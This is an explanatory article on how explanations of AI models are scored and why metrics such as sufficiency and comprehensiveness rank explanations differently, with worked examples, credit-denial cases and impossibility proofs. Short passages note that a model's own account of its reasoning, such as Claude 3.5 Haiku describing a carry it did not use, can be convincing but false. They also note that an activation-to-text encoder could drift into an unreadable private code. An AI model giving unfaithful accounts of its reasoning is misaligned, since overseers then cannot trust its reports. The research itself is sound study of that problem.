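# When Measures of Interpretability Disagree

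## What explanations of AI models are scored on

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model behaved as it did. It might identify which words of a prompt drove the answer, or which internal parts of the model carried out a calculation. Models learn their behaviour from data during training instead of being programmed line by line, so researchers have to work out afterwards how a model arrives at an output, and they can get it wrong. Researchers in interpretability, the field that produces these explanations, therefore score them on several criteria. These include whether an explanation is true of the model, whether it convinces readers, and whether it helps them with a task. An explanation can do well on one criterion and badly on another.

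Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. The model answered 95. When asked how it got there, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. Most readers would accept that explanation, but it was very different from the procedure the researchers found when they traced the activity inside the model as it produced the answer. The model had used two parallel pathways. One estimated the rough size of the sum (somewhere near 92), while the other determined only the last digit, using something like a memorised table entry for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together, the two results gave 95.

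The model's written explanation of how it does sums is convincing but inaccurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion piece, suggests this is because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

The traced account has weaknesses too. Lindsey and colleagues traced the pathways in a substitute model, which imitates the original imperfectly but has parts that are easier to label. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic acknowledges that even on short prompts it captures only a fraction of the computation. An engineer who wants to know how the model adds is still better off with the trace than with the explanation that it carried the 1, but the trace takes far longer to read.

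### The forms an explanation takes

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. In a fact-checking example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), the words "Rodney", "California" and "USA" might get the highest numbers. Some methods delete a word and measure how much the output changes, some calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word's internal representation, and others fit a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near a single input.

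A rationale is a subset of the input, without numerical scores, selected as the reason for the output. For a hostile film review, it might be the phrase "dull and far too long". Researchers often make a rationale from a feature attribution by keeping the few highest-scoring words.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example. It studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name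 to the output.

Inside a network, the word "feature" has a second meaning, a property of the input that the model encodes in its internal activity. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the word "dog" calling up "animal" and "pet". To find such features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Somebody then reads the texts on which a feature is active and writes a label, which serves as the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. They labelled some of their features "preeclampsia", after a complication of pregnancy, and these became active on a list of symptoms that didn't contain the word. Labels can easily be too narrow. For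 example, the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. For example, a model asked for the square root of 0.64 might first work out the square root of 64. The model in the addition example described carrying the 1 after it had answered, which is a slightly different kind of self-explanation. Both kinds are text from the same model that gives the answer, and nothing in how the model generates that text guarantees that it matches the computation.

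### Ablation

Most metrics, meaning the procedures that put a number on a criterion, work by removing something and measuring how the output changes. To test feature attributions and rationales, the experimenter deletes or masks words. To test circuits and internal features, the experimenter ablates an internal signal, which means replacing it with zero, an average, or its value on another input.

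The choice of replacement value matters. Wang and colleagues found zero a poor choice because it is arbitrary and later parts of the network may rely on the signal's usual level. They instead used averages taken over sentences of the same shape that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name goes where but keeps the information that a name goes there. Averages over the original Mary-and-John sentences would have kept too much information, because each of those sentences repeats a name and the repetition is part of what the model uses. To trace individual connections, they used the other-input method, running the model on one sentence while feeding chosen connections the values from a sentence with different names.

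An experimenter can ablate only the parts that the explanation names, or ablate everything else. Either result needs careful interpretation. GPT-2 small contains backup heads that normally do not copy the name to the output but begin to do so once the regular heads are ablated, so removing a component that the model normally relies on may change little. Deleting input words can mislead in the same way. If a review calls a film both "boring" and "tedious", deleting either word alone may not change the model's verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, noted that tests of this sort on input words assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. They described this assumption as part of current practice but did not endorse it.

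### The criteria

Eight criteria recur in the literature, under a good many names.

| Criterion | What it requires | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation is accurate about the model | Fidelity, correctness |
| Sufficiency | The named parts are enough, alone, to reproduce the behaviour | Wang and colleagues call this faithfulness |
| Necessity | The behaviour changes when someone removes the named parts | Comprehensiveness, when the parts are input words |
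| Completeness | The explanation leaves out nothing that the model uses for the behaviour | Sometimes a part of fidelity |
| Minimality | The explanation contains nothing that one could drop | Related to compactness and parsimony |
| Plausibility | People find the explanation convincing, or in line with their own reasons | Persuasiveness, coherence |
| Stability | Similar inputs get similar explanations, and repeated runs get the same one | Robustness, continuity, consistency |
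| Usefulness | The explanation helps a person do a task | Utility |

Faithfulness is the general requirement, but no instrument measures it directly. Sufficiency and necessity are two ways of testing it, and a piece of text can pass one test and fail the other. In a review with two damning sentences, either sentence may be sufficient for a negative verdict, but neither is necessary while the other remains. In "not good", the word "not" is necessary because deleting it flips the verdict, but it isn't sufficient because it supports no verdict on its own.

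Completeness and minimality guard against opposite errors. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares a loan applicant with a scientist. The applicant wants a short list of things to change, and every item on it has to work. The scientist, who is studying a model of protein interactions, can use expert knowledge to rule out spurious items and would rather read a long list than miss a discovery. A minimal explanation can still be long. A circuit of several hundred parts is minimal if the behaviour depends on all of them.

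Researchers disagree about whether completeness should be scored separately. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, groups it with correctness under fidelity, on the grounds that explanations with missing parts and explanations with irrelevant parts both misrepresent the model. For circuits, combining the two would lose information, because a circuit can reproduce a behaviour very well and still omit the backup heads.

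*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a newer kind of explanation, in which one network translates a model's internal activity into text and another network rebuilds the activity from that text. The paper points out that a description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" is highly plausible but may be false. The text could also drift into a private code that the second network decodes perfectly but no person can read, in which case the explanation would be accurate without being plausible.

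Stability covers two properties that Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish. Continuity means that a small change to the input leaves the explanation much the same, and consistency means that a method run twice on the identical input returns the identical explanation. Continuity matters because people apply an explanation of one case to the next. But more continuity is not always better, because if the model reacts sharply to a small change, a faithful explanation should change too. Subhash and colleagues accept that an explanation's stability depends partly on the model's, but add that some methods produce explanations that change faster than the model's output does.

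An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model, so usefulness is not a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are false about the model in every case.

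### Where the criteria came from

Most of this vocabulary dates from 2019 to 2022, when researchers were explaining text classifiers and small language models. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that supported each answer; doctors did some of the marking for a set of articles on medical trials. The benchmark scored the plausibility of a model's rationales by their overlap with the human markings. It scored their faithfulness by how the model's confidence changed when the experimenters deleted the rationale (comprehensiveness) or everything else (sufficiency). In one illustration, the model answers a multiple-choice question with "Forest". Its confidence in that answer should fall when the rationale is deleted and hold up when only the rationale is left. The team said that how to measure faithfulness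 was an open question and declined to favour any one metric.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued for scoring plausibility and faithfulness separately, a distinction they credited to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019). Many papers at the time conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistake that explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also held that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They wanted faithfulness measured by degree rather than as a yes or no, because they expected every explanation to simplify and so be wrong somewhere.

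In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for circuits. A circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), contain all the parts the model uses for the task (completeness), and contain no irrelevant parts (minimality). Their faithfulness is what ERASER had called sufficiency, so a "faithful" circuit and a "faithful" rationale may have passed quite different tests.

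Researchers still use the older metrics. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which examines explanations written in a different language from the input, adopts comprehensiveness and sufficiency from ERASER. There are now many other metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduced or used evaluation metrics, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The names are not yet standard, and Subhash and colleagues observe that what one paper calls robustness, another calls stability and a third calls fidelity.

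### Why two scores disagree

Two metrics that rank the same explanations differently may be measuring different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this accounts for much of the disagreement over feature attributions and rationales. A rationale is only a set of words. It could be read as claiming that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are sufficient for it, and each claim needs a different test. People can also disagree more fundamentally, about what counts as accuracy. One person may hold that an explanation is faithful only if it describes how the model internally computes its output, while another may accept it if removing the parts it names changes the output. More data will not resolve either kind of dispute, because someone has to decide which claim matters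 for the use at hand.

Noise is a more ordinary cause of disagreement. Many metrics average over randomly drawn inputs or random deletions, so a new draw gives a somewhat different score. This can be enough to reverse the ranking of two explanations with close scores. More data does help with this kind of disagreement.

A metric can also fail to measure what it is meant to, and averaging does not fix this. Deleting half the words in a review produces text unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's confidence may drop even if the deleted words did not matter. The metric's definition can also differ from its stated purpose. DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as a measure of whether the rationale includes all the features needed for the prediction, but the score measures only how far confidence falls when the rationale is deleted. Suppose a model needs both "not"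 and "good" to make its prediction, and the rationale contains only "not". Deleting "not" sharply lowers the model's confidence, so the rationale scores high even though it omits "good".

These causes overlap. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of replacement value in an ablation may be part of deciding what to measure in one setting and a source of measurement error in another. Repeating a measurement reveals noise, but a metric that measures the wrong thing can give the same wrong ranking every time. To detect that problem, researchers need ground truth, a known correct account of the model's workings to compare the score with. Ordinary trained models don't come with one, so researchers build special models or training data for which they know the answer in advance.

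## How two definitions of faithfulness rank the same explanations in opposite order

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both metrics of faithfulness, and papers often report them together. They can rank two rationales in opposite orders even without any measurement error.

Write s(x) for the model's confidence, on the full input x, in the answer it gave. For a rationale R, DeYoung and colleagues defined the metrics as follows:

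sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

Lower is better for sufficiency, and higher is better for comprehensiveness.

Suppose a film review reads "dreadful, not good", and a model responds to its words like this (the numbers are invented):

| Words the model receives | Confidence that the review is negative |
|---|---|
| dreadful, not, good | 1.0 |
| dreadful | 0.7 |
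| not | 0.2 |
| dreadful, good | 0.7 |
| not, good | 0.9 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the rationales "dreadful" and "not" in opposite order. Keeping only "dreadful" lowers the model's confidence by 0.3, while keeping only "not" lowers it by 0.8, so "dreadful" ranks higher on sufficiency. Deleting "dreadful" lowers confidence by 0.1, while deleting "not" lowers it by 0.3, so "not" ranks higher on comprehensiveness.

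The order reverses because "not" and "good" together can stand in for "dreadful". "Dreadful" is strong evidence on its own, but removing it hardly matters while the other two words remain. "Not" is weak evidence on its own, but removing it breaks up the pair, and the leftover "good" adds nothing to "dreadful". Comprehensiveness depends on what the rest of the input can do without the rationale, while sufficiency doesn't depend on the rest at all. (Parts of a network can stand in for one another too, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.)

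### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric that uses the individual numbers in a feature attribution. They treat an attribution φ as a prediction. If an experimenter subtracts some change I from the input, the attribution predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, which is each feature's number times the change in that feature, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction, so lower is better:

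infidelity(φ) = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

The choice of which changes to average over can by itself reverse a ranking. Suppose that, in the review that calls a film both "boring" and "tedious", deleting either word alone changes nothing but deleting both lowers the model's confidence by 0.8. If the experimenter deletes one word at a time, attributing 0 to each word gives an infidelity of 0, and attributing 0.4 to each gives 0.16. If the experimenter deletes both words together, attributing 0 to each gives an infidelity of 0.64, and attributing 0.4 to each gives 0.

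Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. When the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the gradient (the sensitivity of the output to each feature) has the lowest infidelity. When the experimenter sets one feature at a time to zero, the best attribution, once multiplied by the input values, is the drop that each removal causes. When the experimenter removes random groups of features with certain probabilities, it is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. To compute it, one adds the features one by one, records how much each changes the score, and averages over every possible order. Whichever of "boring" and "tedious" is added first adds 0.8 to the score and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.4. Several well-known attribution methods are therefore optimal, each under a different version of infidelity.

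### A metric as three choices

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in strictly opposite orders. They used a single small model to prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent. The model has four input features and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Infidelity here averages over these four single removals. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attribution values.

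| Attribution to features 1–4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution ranks first on each metric. The attribution that perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature comes last on the other two metrics, because the model scores only 1 out of 20 with just features 1 and 2, but 6 with just features 3 and 4. Removing features one at a time reveals neither score. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score, and dividing every score by 20 turns the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking.

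To find out where such differences come from, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote each metric as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses into one number. Comprehensiveness uses only one altered input, the one without the rationale, so there is nothing to combine. A drop in confidence counts in the explanation's favour. Infidelity uses many altered inputs, counts a small squared error in the explanation's favour, and averages the results. They accepted a rewriting only if it ranked every pair of explanations exactly as the original metric does. They sorted the eight metrics that passed into three families.

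| Family | Metric | How the experimenter alters the input | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Makes changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The attribution predicts the change in score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Replaces random groups of features, all of one size | The group's total attribution tracks the change in score |
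| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Deletes the rationale | The score drops |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Disturbs more and more of the top-ranked features | The score drops quickly |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Adds noise to the top-ranked features | The score moves, up or down |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Keeps only the rationale | The score stays high |
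| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Restores the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image | The score recovers quickly |
| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Adds noise to all the other features | The score stays where it was |

Metrics from the same family can disagree. If disturbing a word makes the model more confident, a rationale that contains the word gets a lower comprehensiveness score but a higher PGI score.

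### Different claims or faulty measurements

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because a rationale has no definite claim behind it. Highlighting "dreadful" could mean that the word is enough for a negative verdict, which is roughly true of the model above, or that the verdict depends on the word, which is nearly false. An attribution can be read in even more ways, as a forecast of score changes, a ranking, or just a way to pick out the top few features. On this view, the demand for faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies the claim, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness can both be right because they test different claims.

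One of the two rival accounts they consider is that the metrics are imperfect instruments for a single quantity, like two inaccurate thermometers in the same room. They reply that each rewriting reproduces its metric exactly, so the metrics must define different quantities. This reply isn't enough by itself, because two inaccurate thermometers also give different, definite readings even though the room has one temperature. The three-word review supports their conclusion better. Its five scores contain no noise, yet a person who knows all five still can't say whether "dreadful" or "not" is the more faithful rationale without deciding what a rationale is supposed to claim.

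Measurement error can also contribute, since deleting words leaves odd text such as "dreadful good". In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) take this objection much further. They argue that metrics such as PGI depend on the model's behaviour on artificial inputs unlike any real data. They add that a suitable choice of perturbation makes PGI exactly reproduce either of two popular attribution methods, SHAP, which uses Shapley values, or LIME, which fits a simple model around one input. The chosen method then gets a perfect score, which they think disqualifies the metric.

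Their replacement, AXE, takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and tests whether those features alone are enough to predict the model's output from the most similar real cases in the dataset. In their tests, it caught every attempt to disguise a discriminatory model by changing how the model behaves on artificial inputs. But AXE also assumes that an explanation should name the features that predict the output. If a dataset has two identical columns and the model uses only one, an explanation that names the unused column predicts the output equally well and gets the same AXE score. Using real inputs removes one source of error, but someone still has to decide whether an explanation should instead name the features the model uses.

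The other rival account is that the disagreement reflects a deeper dispute over whether accuracy concerns the model's internal computation or only its responses to altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues reject this because all eight metrics test explanations against the same thing, the model's scores on inputs. But this is partly because their conditions for a rewriting admit only metrics of that kind, and they set aside tests that alter the model itself, such as retraining it on data without the top-ranked features. They limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales. The rival account is harder to dismiss for circuits, which are meant to describe the internal computation.

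### Reasons for refusing credit

If a metric needs a claim, the claim ought to come from how the explanation is used. Shanklin and colleagues applied this idea to credit denials in the United States. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the principal reasons. The regulation's official interpretation requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders commit to a reason, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their record or correct a mistake in it.

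Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to choose the reasons a lender gives for an adverse decision when a model predicts the risk of default. They worked at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that a lender could name in a notice to the applicant. The lender picks a reference profile that would gain approval, then switches the factors one by one from the reference's values to the applicant's, in every order. A factor's contribution is the average change in the score across these orders when that factor is switched, and the notice lists the factors with the largest contributions.

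Shanklin and colleagues showed that choosing reasons this way gives the same result as maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. They then asked whether the setting justifies the comparisons this involves. They started with the reference profile, which they concluded should be close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, and the official interpretation lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. Applicants also learn more from the standard they narrowly missed than from an excellent profile far above their own. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its authors illustrated it with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

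The advice to stay near the approval standard narrows the choice of reference but doesn't settle it. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the worse score. When they used the same model to compare the applicant with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27 percent of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most. A lender could therefore follow the advice and still send a letter giving either one as the main reason.

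Joint effects are a harder problem. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the risk score, though neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

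Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes it to neither, as with "boring" and "tedious". The regulation doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't require a lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat joint effects, and they leave the other two choices (what counts as a good response, and how to pool) for future work. The analysis therefore settles only part of one of the three choices, even with a statute, an official interpretation and a recorded legislative purpose to draw on.

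### How often attribution metrics disagreed in practice

Researchers noticed these conflicts in trained models well before anyone analysed them this way. The early comparisons, from 2019 to 2023, covered image classifiers, small text classifiers and models of tabular data.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained one classifier on small photographs and scored four attribution methods on it. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the model. They then altered pixels in order of attributed relevance. When they altered the most relevant pixels first, SHAP or a gradient-based method ranked best, depending on whether the replacement was a random colour or the average one. When they altered the least relevant pixels first, which should barely change the classifier's score if the attribution is good, the ranking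 reversed and the edge detector did best. An explanation that ignores the model cannot be faithful to it, so the least-relevant-first metric was at least partly measuring something else. The team traced some of the effect to large patches of plain colour, which an edge detector gives low relevance and which can be altered with little loss of information. They presented their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as an estimate of how often it does.

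DeYoung and colleagues' published scores also contain reversals between attributions from gradients and attributions from attention weights, the model's internal weighting of the words it draws on. Gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets but worse on sufficiency in five. The sufficiency gaps in those five were only 0.009 to 0.015, so noise may explain some of them. Still, the same method scored best on both measures in every dataset, LIME in six and gradients in one.

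*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives a starker example from a one-line film review. Of four attributions, LIME's ranked last on sufficiency but first on a metric that counts how many top-ranked words must be deleted to flip the prediction. An attribution made by deleting each word in turn ranked first on sufficiency and last on the other metric.

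To decide which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues measured how often each metric scored a real method's attribution above a set of random numbers. For BERT, a widely used text model, comprehensiveness did so in 77 percent of pairs and sufficiency in 74 percent, and they recommended both metrics on this basis. A metric that checks only whether deleting the single top word flips the prediction did so in 8 percent, because deleting one word usually doesn't flip it and the two attributions tie. This is a weak test, since two metrics can both pass it and still rank two real methods differently. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports softened versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that passed the random-numbers test more often than the originals (0.53 against 0.39, and 0.46 against 0.35, on a partly different set of tasks), yet the metrics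 still ranked the attribution methods differently. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) has since extended the test to written explanations, using models that researchers had edited.

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) is the most pessimistic of the early comparisons, and probably too pessimistic. It applied three metrics to five tabular datasets and found "little consensus". But two of the metrics, PGI and one that disturbs features in order of importance, picked the same three best attributions in the same order on every dataset. The third, bottleneck distance, gave different results. It scores an explanation by its similarity to the other candidates. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it has no built-in notion of faithfulness, so if most candidates are bad, a bad one will probably win.

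Their more worrying result is about PGI alone. On a dataset of spam emails with 57 features, they ran one attribution method with several different reference inputs. One reference gave the best PGI when they disturbed up to 11 top-ranked features, another was best for 12 to 41, and a third for more than 41. They had no theoretical reason to prefer any of these cut-offs.

None of these figures measures how often two metrics reverse the order of two explanations of the same output. The four-feature proof uses one contrived model to show that reversals exist. The comparisons on trained models mostly measured other things, such as average scores for whole methods or success against random numbers. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) does compare metrics case by case on written explanations, and found that two of them disagreed on 36 to 54 percent of questions in one dataset,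 depending on the model. But those metrics passed or failed single explanations, so the result doesn't show how often rankings reverse either.

This kind of analysis also can't show which definition is best for safety. Suppose the confidence in the film-review example were instead a model's tendency to give a dangerous answer. An engineer who plans to prevent the answer by filtering out "dreadful" needs comprehensiveness, which shows that the filter would barely reduce that tendency. A colleague who wants to know whether "dreadful" can set off the answer by itself needs sufficiency, which shows that it can. Writing the metrics out as three choices shows that the engineers are asking different questions, but which question matters more depends on what the model could do and who might misuse it.

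## Proofs that some criteria cannot all be met at once

Two metrics may rank a pair of explanations in opposite order and still both rank a third explanation higher. For the review "dreadful, not good", a rationale made of all three words scores perfectly on sufficiency. Deleting those words leaves the model with no text, so the rationale should also do well on comprehensiveness. But it is as long as the review, so it explains nothing. Researchers have proved that for some models no explanation can avoid this kind of conflict, either between accuracy and size or between usefulness and stability. The proofs rest on strict definitions, and some of the researchers' conclusions go further than the proofs.

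### A much simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates it. A three-line rule that predicts a credit model's decisions would be an explanation in this sense. Rao measures the complexity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. No general procedure can calculate K, but one can still prove things about it. The complexity gap theorem is:

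if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

The constant c depends only on the programming language. An explanation much simpler than the model gives a different output from the model on at least one input. If the explanation g matched the model f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is impossible.

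The theorem does not limit how often the model and the explanation disagree. Rao distinguishes the worst-case error (the largest gap between f and g on any input) from the expected error (the average gap over inputs seen in practice). If a model answers yes or no, a much simpler explanation must give at least one wrong answer, but that could be one in a billion. If the model gives a continuous score, even the worst-case error may be too small to matter, because Rao's lower bound on it is the smallest distance between two different scores, which is zero.

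Rao gets a larger error for functions with no pattern to summarise. One example is a table that lists a yes-or-no answer for every input, with each answer decided by a coin flip. According to Rao's theorem, any explanation even slightly shorter than the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because an explanation that copies 60 percent of the table and answers "no" to everything else is wrong on only about 20 percent. For large tables, Rao's argument works for explanations shorter than roughly 18 percent of the table. Trained models aren't random functions, although Rao suggests that complex systems may behave like them in some regions.

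Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible explanation error all at once. The proof assumes that the minimum error grows as models become more complex, but the bound it relies on doesn't grow with complexity. A narrower conclusion does follow, which is that a regulator can't get a short explanation with no errors if the model is complex enough.

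The theorem still allows simple explanations to be accurate in some cases. A simple model can have a perfect explanation that is equally simple. An explanation can also cover only the inputs near a given one, where the smallest achievable error is never larger than it is over all inputs. For example, suppose a model's score changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The score at the given input is then within δ of the score at every input closer than δ/L, so a single number describes the model there, however complicated it is elsewhere.

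### The four-way conflict

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also consider the model's performance. They argue that four conditions can't all hold at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well in it, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful.

An AI assigns a probability Q(y | x) to each output y when given the input x. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation e completely faithful if a fixed computer program can read it and calculate those probabilities to any precision. Interpretability is much harder to define, so they use a necessary condition instead, that the explanation be short enough to read. This rules out using the model's weights as the explanation. A model with 7 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, has 56 billion bits of weights. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night gets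 through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take 14 years.

Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, their result is:

−log Q(y | x) + length of e in bits ≥ C(y | x)

C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Its average over the true inputs and outputs measures the environment's complexity. The term −log Q(y | x) is small when the AI gives the true output a high probability, so a low average means good performance. If the right-hand side is large, the AI must perform badly or its explanation must be long.

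The proof treats the explanation e as part of a compressed file. Anyone who has e can calculate the AI's probabilities and use them to build a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for y takes about −log Q(y | x) bits. Together, the explanation and the codeword are enough to reconstruct y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so.

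Suzuki and Wang chose C over entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability, because an inequality with entropy on the right-hand side would imply nothing about explanations. No model's average −log Q can fall below the entropy of the true outputs, so the performance term alone would satisfy the inequality. To show that the two measures can differ, they describe an environment in which the correct output is always the same long string with no pattern. The string's entropy is zero because the output is perfectly predictable, but any program that produces it has to be long.

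This example also shows that the inequality sets only a weak lower bound on the length of an explanation. A program can always produce y by printing it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of y. The bound is therefore at most about one bit for a yes-or-no verdict and about 200 words for a 200-word reply. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to explanations of the whole model by noting that these must be at least about as long as an explanation for any single input, but the resulting bound is still not much larger than the length of a single output.

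They conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are always incomplete. That is probably right for large language models, but their inequality supports it less well than the complexity gap theorem does when combined with the plausible assumption that no short program behaves exactly like such a model. They acknowledge that their proof covers only completely faithful explanations and leave partly faithful ones to future work. In the meantime, they recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, or using a simpler model where people can accept worse performance.

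### Recourse against robustness

A person turned down by an automated system may care less about how the model works than about what to change. Recourse is a change that is within the person's reach and leads to a good enough outcome. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that feature attributions can't always provide recourse while also being robust. They use "robust" in the strict sense of continuous, which means the explanation never jumps as the input changes.

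Suppose a person can change the input x by at most a distance δ. An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, whenever some change within that distance gives a good enough outcome, φ(x) points in the direction of such a change. This requirement is lenient, since the length of φ(x) doesn't matter and any direction that works is acceptable. By the theorem, under mild conditions, for every measure of benefit that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, there is a continuous model f for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

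The model can be as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the score by at least 1 and can move x by up to 2 in either direction. From x = −1, moving right gets no further than x = 1, where the score is the same, but moving left to −3 raises it from 1 to 9. Only moving left works below −0.75, and only moving right works above 0.75, so the attribution must be negative in the first range and positive in the second. Because the attribution is continuous, it must be zero somewhere between them. At that point the person could reach the goal by moving in either direction, but the attribution indicates neither.

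Fokkema and colleagues gave a practical example, a website that checks profile photos. It computes the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and rejects the photo if the result is too low. This is x² again, with x as the difference in brightness. On one rejected photo, the gradient-based methods gave every pixel a score of zero, although darkening the background would have made the photo acceptable. SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive one. Neither helps the user, because making the whole photo darker or lighter doesn't change the difference in brightness.

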